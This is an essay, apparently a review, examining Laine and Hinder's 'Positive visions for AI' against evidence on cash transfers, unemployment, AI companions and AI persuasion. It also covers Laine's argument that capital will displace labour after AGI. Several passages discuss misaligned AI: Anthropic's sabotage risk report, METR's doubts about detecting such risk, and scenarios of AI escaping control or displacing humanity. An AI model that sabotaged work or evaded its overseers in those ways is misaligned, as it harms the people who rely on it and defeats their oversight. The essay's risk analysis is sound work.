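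AI might do all of these things better, but Laine and Hinder don't think that would spoil them. Parents hang a child's finger painting on the wall without claiming it's better than a Van Gogh. Athletes get pride, skill and status from trying to win Olympic events, though nobody needs to win one to survive. In their view, more and more human activity would be like this, with people inventing games to challenge one another. Chess is evidence for this, since millions of people still play it decades after computers overtook the world champion. But mathematicians and doctors, unlike chess players, often expect their work to be useful, so they might find it harder to carry on as hobbyists.

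Laine and Hinder also suspect that people underrate how happy *others* would be in such a world, because people tend to think they are happier than their peers. That bias could equally lead readers to overrate how happy they themselves would be.

They offer four small-scale examples of life after scarcity:

- The French bourgeoisie, whom they describe as a wealthy leisure class that emerged in the sixteenth century, refined their tastes and discussed literature, politics and philosophy in salons.
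- The Victorian upper class went to balls, hunted foxes, gardened and did charitable work, and a few did serious science.
- People at Burning Man, an annual festival in the desert, bring a week's food, water and shelter and build a temporary city full of art and music.
- Rich startup founders in the San Francisco Bay Area take up creative pursuits and sometimes live communally.

None of these groups is much like humanity as a whole. Founders are unusually driven and have already succeeded at something, while people choose to go to Burning Man and go home after a week. The Victorian rich relied on servants, and even the festival depends on food and equipment made by paid workers. Machines would do that work in the future Laine and Hinder imagine, so this dependence doesn't rule out such a life for everyone. But leisure gave Victorian gentlemen status because most people had to work, so it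 would no longer do so if everyone had it.

### What happens when people get money or lose work

Trials that give money to randomly chosen people are a better test. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people in Germany who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 similar people who did not. All were aged 21 to 40 when the trial began, lived alone and had below-average incomes. The money raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile. It improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients slept more, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and saved about a third of the money. The gains had barely faded eighteen months after the payments stopped.

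A larger American trial was much less encouraging. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and mental health improved markedly in the first year, but by the second the two groups were no different on either measure. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American money did less because it went to households of three people on average, so each recipient had less control over it, and because Germany has a stronger safety net. Both explanations are plausible, but neither trial tested them.

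How people used their free time matters more for the essay. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients in the American trial worked one to two hours a week less and spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in exercise, childcare or self-improvement. This is no sign of people moving towards self-actualisation, though rest is a perfectly good use of an extra hour. Recipients in the German trial showed no drop in labour force participation, and Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to their gains. So both trials mainly show what money does for people who keep their jobs. Three years is also too short for anyone to plan a life around the payments.

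Lottery wins last longer, but the studies that Bohmann and colleagues review differ on whether winners are more satisfied with their lives. Part of the difficulty is that people who buy more tickets win more often, so winners differ from other people even before they win. Kim and Oswald (2021), in *Happy lottery winners and lottery-ticket bias*, asked 5,626 people in Singapore how much they spent on tickets. After correcting for that spending, they found that a windfall was associated with a substantial improvement in wellbeing.

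Evidence on unemployment bears more directly on life without work. People adapt to most misfortunes, but the long-term unemployed stay dissatisfied, which seems to count against Laine and Hinder. VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier* examines why by looking at what happens when long-term unemployed people in Germany retire. They still have no job, but nobody expects them to have one. An average man's life satisfaction then rises by about 0.3 points out of 10, and by nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work. For comparison, getting married raises it by about 0.2. The unemployed also feel about as good as employed people during an ordinary day, so their unhappiness seems to come from how they judge their lives. If so, much of it might disappear in a world where nobody was expected to have a job.

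But work also gives people something that money alone does not. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. For two months, one group had a part-time job recording what their neighbours were doing, a second got the same money without the job, and a third got neither. The job raised an index of psychological and social wellbeing by 0.21, while the cash raised it by an insignificant 0.06. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of those would have done so even if it meant giving up an easy activity that paid about $2.50, which was as much as the average participant's savings.

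This fits poorly with Maslow's hierarchy, since people in severe poverty were giving up money for a need higher in the hierarchy. The clearest explanation in the data is that the job made people feel more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the camps, where refugees can't legally work and spend about eight hours a day napping or idle. Free time need not be so empty in a rich society with clubs, schools and theatres.

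Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Austria, where a pilot programme guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed in one town. Nearly everyone accepted, and the jobs gave them daily structure, social contact, a shared purpose and recognition. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, the economists who wrote the brief, evaluated the Austrian programme, and Kasy also worked on the German cash trial. They conclude that cash gives people security and autonomy but doesn't reliably provide the other benefits of work, especially for people who are already disadvantaged. A world without jobs would need another source of those benefits. Laine and Hinder's games and crafts could be one, but a UBI alone would not create them.

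### Status and meaning

Laine and Hinder acknowledge a gloomier view of human nature. They note that people play ruthless status games, perhaps most of all when their other needs are met, and point to accounts of wealthy Manhattan women and of nightlife. They give the liberal answer that nobody has the right to forbid petty dramas and competitions if people want them, and add that there will be joy and love as well. This is a good reason not to police people's lives, but it doesn't show that people would be happy. Plenty can't end competition for rank, because only one person can come first. Having many separate games might still soften it, since someone who loses at one could do well at another.

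Laine and Hinder take the loss of meaning more seriously. They think adversity is one of the greatest sources of meaning, and give the examples of soldiers landing on D-Day and a poor parent of four working three jobs. But they argue that adversity can be meaningful with less suffering and loss, and they welcome the fact that a good future will be "shallower, in a sense". Few people would bring back the war to recover the meaning. Even so, they may concede too much. In the German trial, recipients' lives became easier and their sense of purpose grew, so hardship and meaning don't always go together. Bringing up a child or mastering an instrument would still be hard without poverty.

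A LessWrong reader wanted bolder pleasures, such as resurrected dinosaurs and a perfectly realistic simulation of Hogwarts. Rudolf and Hinder replied that no future centred on entertainment would move them. They assumed that people would be happy developing themselves without great adversity, and admitted that the whole "transhumanist utopia" would look less promising if this were wrong.

### Longer lives and sharper minds

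Laine and Hinder's most ambitious hopes are for medicine. They say more than 50 million people die against their will each year, and they call this a moral tragedy. They think medicine could eventually cure every cause of death and disability, and that AI should help it get there as fast as possible. They object to *involuntary* death, so their hope doesn't require anyone to live forever. However, they offer no mechanism beyond faster research, and in their reply to the same reader they accepted that benefits to human biology might lag well behind AI's other effects because of regulation and the need for real-world data.

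"Positive visions for AI" also describes unequal intelligence as one of the world's greatest inequalities, since some people struggle in simple jobs while others have minds like the mathematician John von Neumann's. AI tutors and assistants could help soon, and brain implants or new medicine could later raise intelligence. Enhancement could reduce the inequality, but it would widen the gap if the rich bought it years before everyone else.

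### Would AI companions replace friends?

Among other things, their jobs helped the refugees and the Austrian workers feel valued by other people, so anything that weakened human ties could matter a great deal. Laine and Hinder fear that AI friends and partners could weaken them. A companion that never leaves or argues offers more safety and control than a person does, and might coddle its user. They note that many users of Replika, an AI companion app, were distressed when it began to allow only "PG-rated" conversations. In the worst case they imagine, people hoard computing credits to spend on their companions, lose touch with each other and stop having children.

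In a controlled trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether having one at all does harm.

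### Starting from wellbeing

A month after Laine and Hinder, the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo published a similar appeal in The Gradient, *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. They took the opposite starting point, research on what makes lives go well, and valued a larger economy only so far as it improves people's lives. Lehman and Ngo found no agreed theory of wellbeing, but wide agreement on many of its ingredients, such as close relationships, meaningful work, and a sense of growth and achievement. They want AI companies to measure how their products affect these ingredients and to train models on the results.

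This leads them to different advice. They think AI companions may benefit some users, but suggest building ones that teach the social skills people need to find human company. They also propose selective automation, in which AI helps people with tasks they find meaningful instead of taking those tasks over. This fits the evidence from the refugee camps and Austria better than a plan to automate work first and look for meaning afterwards.

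They recognise a danger in their own method, since an AI that optimised a poor measure of happiness might keep people content by taking decisions away from them. They therefore want many imperfect measures and no single target. They say less about where the wealth for a good life would come from, which is where Laine and Hinder's essay is strongest. Selective automation also has an obvious financial problem, because an employer saves the same wage by automating a job whether or not the worker loved it.

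## What could prevent this future, and does the essay show a way to it?

Laine and Hinder say little about what could go wrong, because their essay is about the benefits, but they concede that the plausible dangers include human extinction. People might fail to align or control AI. Even if they succeed, those in power might no longer depend on educated workers, and would then have less reason to look after everyone else. AI might also become so persuasive that people no longer changed one another's minds.

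Laine and Hinder compare steering AI to running a nuclear reactor, and don't conclude that AI is bad. A reactor operator, they write, wouldn't ask whether uranium is good or bad, but would try to keep the reaction in the narrow range between dying out and exploding, where it produces useful power. This is a sensible way to think about a technology that could cure diseases or kill everyone. But a reactor's operators share one control room and agree on what they want from it, while the rival companies and governments building AI would each steer it somewhere different. Physicists can also predict what a reactor will do, whereas Laine and Hinder stress that a technology's social effects are so hard to foresee that scholars still argue about past cases, such as whether the stirrup caused feudalism.

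### Can anyone control it yet?

Laine and Hinder think it is obviously risky to create something smarter, faster and more capable than people. People would have to align it, or control it by stopping it from doing things they don't like. Alignment and control both had unsolved technical problems in 2024. Laine and Hinder point out that the heads of all the top AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that well-informed people take the risk seriously, but not how large it is.

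Anthropic now publishes estimates of the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. For July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

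That offers little reassurance about the future Laine and Hinder want. The larger benefits they hope for, such as cures for every disease, require models far more capable than those of July 2026. As models approach that level, METR's main reason for thinking them safe will disappear.

### Could AI talk people out of their own opinions?

Laine and Hinder imagine superhuman persuasion going wrong in two ways. Governments with the most computing power could drown every new human idea in persuasive arguments for keeping things as they are. Or, with nobody in charge, AI could find the most contagious ideas, which would spread whether or not they helped anyone.

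The largest experiments so far address part of this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Those are relative gains, so a conversation that would have shifted someone's opinion by 8 points might shift it by 12. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The successful methods worked by packing conversations with information, and where they made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

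Developers can train AI for persuasion, but doing so may make its claims less accurate. The participants mostly heard from one AI at a time, though, and both of the feared futures depend on what happens when many persuaders compete. Laine later doubted that persuasion alone would give AI control over people. In a scenario published in February 2025, Laine imagines AIs that are more persuasive than any human by 2030 but can't steer individuals at will, because they compete with every other influence on a person. That makes the government version more worrying, since a government can suppress those other influences. In the same scenario, Chinese AI checks almost every digital message in the country by 2028.

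### How power could stop depending on people

The July essay devotes one paragraph to a danger that Laine later explored further. Eighteenth-century monarchs would have found it hard to imagine how the steam engine could threaten them, but it helped cause social changes that eventually took away their power. Modern states need large, educated workforces. AGI could end that need, and with it their incentive to keep people educated and prosperous, "or to have people around at all".

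Five months later Laine, again writing as L Rudolf L (2024), developed this into a full argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. "Capital" here means factories, data centres and software as well as the money that pays for them. AI lets capital replace labour in more and more tasks, because a company can pay for computing power instead of hiring someone.

At present, talent is hard to buy. Gifted people are rare, employers without the same gifts struggle to recognise them, and many of the best care more about their work than their pay. Laine's example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which began two years before SpaceX but fell far behind it. Laine adds that Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, though a reader disputed this. AI removes the difficulty, because anyone who can afford the computing power can run copies of the best AI researcher.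 An investor could fund hundreds of startups run by AIs without looking for a founder. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, and gifted people without it would lose their usual way of competing with those who have it.

Laine then argues that states treat people well partly because of moral ideas from the Enlightenment, and partly because wealth and technology made it affordable to help them. But states also had selfish reasons. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers, who could strike if it ignored them. Once AI runs the economy and the army, a strike would no longer threaten anyone. Feudal lords exploited their peasants because they lived off what the peasants produced. After labour-replacing AI, the powerful wouldn't need to exploit people and could neglect them instead.

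A UBI could easily become affordable, but it might not solve this. Laine supposes that American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, for that 1% to be worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. If it doubled every three months, that would take four years. But the payments would depend on the goodwill of the state or of the AI companies' owners, and the recipients would have nothing to withhold if the payments stopped. Laine therefore wants people to lock in that goodwill "while we have leverage". Democracy is the best thing in their favour, but by Laine's figure only about 13% of people live in a liberal democracy.

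In the last step, existing advantages become permanent. Laine relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Without such an event, people who own little when AI replaces labour will be unable to earn their way up. At best, the result would be "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where someone is important because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. At worst, competition would slowly move resources from people to AIs until humanity died out.

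The July essay assumes a UBI will provide food and shelter so that people can pursue higher things. By December, the main problem had become whether anyone would keep paying it. The later argument also weakens the earlier essay's examples of life after scarcity, because the French bourgeoisie, the Victorian upper class and the startup founders mostly owned the wealth they lived on, unlike people who would depend on a UBI.

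### The intelligence curse and its remedies

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the future they fear with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A government funded by oil or minerals rather than by its people's work gains little by building schools.

The resource curse isn't universal. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 per person. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers' policies depend on how threatened they feel. If so, Oman offers less reassurance about AI, because a ruler with an army of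 machines would have less to fear. Norway is more encouraging, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A shift from taxing wages to taxing AI companies would show that a state needed its workers less, but not that it had begun to neglect them. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and still looks after its citizens.

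They group their remedies under three verbs: avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting catastrophe means protecting the world against misuse and rogue AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the rollout of Covid vaccines. These protections would save lives and remove the strongest argument for giving one authority control of AI, which they think is the most likely way to trigger the curse.

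To diffuse AI, Laine and Drago would first build tools that make people more productive, instead of agents that replace them. Cheap open models and data that people control themselves would help small businesses compete with the AI companies. Later, each person would have AI agents aligned to them individually, which would use that person's taste and local knowledge to earn them an income. Workshop Labs, Laine and Drago's company, worked on models of this kind. Laine and Drago would also ban AIs from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Democratising means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve, so that voters can override the interests of a rich minority.

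These remedies depend on one another. Spreading powerful AI also spreads the means to do harm, so it is safe only if the hardening works. The remedies also need time. When Drago and Laine wrote, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They calculated that, on that trend, AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks reliably, though they expected breakthroughs to shorten this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would roughly halve the wait. Drago and Laine accept that keeping people useful is a temporary fix, and it now looks likely to last less time than they hoped.

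### Would power really freeze?

One reader of the December essay argued that "capital" is too broad a category. When labour is cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity and rare earths, and this splits the powerful into rival camps. The reader added that Amazon gets about 80% of its revenue from retail, so it would suffer if ordinary people had nothing to spend. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are themselves capital, and that AIs' buying power might come to matter more than people's. Another reader noted that Roman emperors and medieval lords also thought their order would last, and that fast-changing technology is an odd reason to predict that the social order will stay fixed. But a struggle among owners helps people who own nothing only if one side needs their support. So the prediction that today's elite will stay on top is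 weaker than the prediction that most people will lose their leverage.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this kind of argument may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already make large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled and especially the elderly. The rich keep paying partly because they also fund a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat on taxes, and such an arrangement need not end. This is a good reply to the claim that states support only those they need. But today's pensioners live in countries that need workers, and those workers expect to be old one day.

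Trammell and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, also see why people might want a firmer guarantee. They sort the proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
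| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder for them |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect dividends themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own | They can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it |

The kill switch would restore something like workers' power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that it may sound cartoonish and that a bad version would be immensely risky, but the milder options lack this leverage. Shareholders depend on courts to enforce their rights, and someone who controlled the army could ignore the courts. Even so, wide ownership would probably be harder to undo than a UBI, because taking property from millions of shareholders is more visible than letting a payment shrink each year.

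### Is the vision radical enough?

The LessWrong reader who wanted bolder pleasures than Laine and Hinder offered also expected a different future. In a typical good outcome, this reader thought, everyone would live as an uploaded mind or in a simulation, with experiences that are hard to imagine now, and a friendly superintelligence would settle UBI and ageing within days. Laine and Hinder replied that things may well get very wild, but that the world would still pass through intermediate steps, even if quickly. They described general forces, such as agreements that are easier to reach and AI that improves AI, because those should keep working in stranger futures too. They also admitted that they had avoided listing concrete outcomes largely because "it's hard".

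The defence is reasonable. Nobody in 1750 could have listed antibiotics and aeroplanes, but someone might have seen that machines would make goods cheaper. By that standard, the July essay's worst omission is the incentives of the powerful, not uploaded minds. It mentions those incentives and then leaves them out of its picture of the good future. The reader came close to this problem by pointing out that if minds run on computers, someone with twice as much computing power could live twice as long, so even uploaded people would have something scarce to divide. Laine and Hinder called this a good point.

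### A route with dates

Laine's February 2025 scenario describes the years from 2025 to 2040 in order, which the July essay avoided doing. By the late 2020s, office workers mostly supervise AIs and approve their decisions. Companies rarely fire people, because it causes trouble and profits are good, but they stop hiring, so young people suffer first. About 40 million humanoid robots ship in 2033. Robots built in 2035 alone can do the work of about 1.1 billion people.

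Governments try to share the gains, with poor results. America lends ordinary citizens money to start local robot businesses, but well-connected families take the licences. In the European Union nearly everyone lives on state payments from a patronage system too complicated to understand without AI. By the middle of the decade hardly anyone can rise in society, and many ambitious people retreat into games that simulate achievement. North Korea lets much of its population starve. In the late 2030s medicine can cure every disease, and Americans' life expectancy rises faster than they age. By 2040 the world manufactures more than a thousand times as much as it did in 2025, and governments struggle to justify spending even 1% of their resources on people.

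This future contains much of what Laine and Hinder asked for in July. It has household robots, cures and enormous wealth, and its engineers learn to control AIs' goals in time. It is still bleak, because people have almost no say in what happens. So even a complete list of benefits doesn't show whether a future is worth aiming at.

Readers objected that progress in the scenario seems to slow mysteriously around 2030. Laine answered that AI research keeps accelerating, but that experiments take time and few things are held back by a lack of intelligence. One critic expected that within a year or two there would be a robot economy that grows as fast as grass, doubling in a week or less. Laine's robots multiply more slowly. Their capacity grows from the equivalent of about 1 billion workers in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling about every five months. Nobody can yet settle how fast the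 change would be, but the speed matters for the remedies, because a policy of keeping people useful while democracies adapt has little value if the whole change takes two years.

A vision can also guide action without giving dates. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes AIs that do what people ask, AIs that act on their own judgement, enhanced human brains, and a world where people never build such AI. It considers what someone who wants each outcome should work on. For the first, that includes research on how AI can learn what people value. Laine and Hinder never choose between the first two. Their tax-return assistant waits for instructions, but AIs that run a loop of invention and growth would have to make many decisions themselves. People who let their AIs decide more might also outcompete people who don't, so the first vision could turn into the second without anyone choosing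 it.

A later overview of positive visions on the EA Forum finds that they generally lack an account of the transition, when AI is already powerful but it isn't settled who will control it. Of the overview's five groups of visions, Laine and Hinder's essay best fits the one in which abundance and cheap agreements make cooperation more attractive than conflict. That group assumes that no single actor can impose its will, which Laine doubts in later work. The overview also finds that better tools for establishing facts and reaching agreements would help with nearly every vision, so people could build them before agreeing on which future they want. Laine and Hinder expected such tools to be one of AI's benefits. On the route Laine later described, the tools would need to arrive while ordinary people still had bargaining power.
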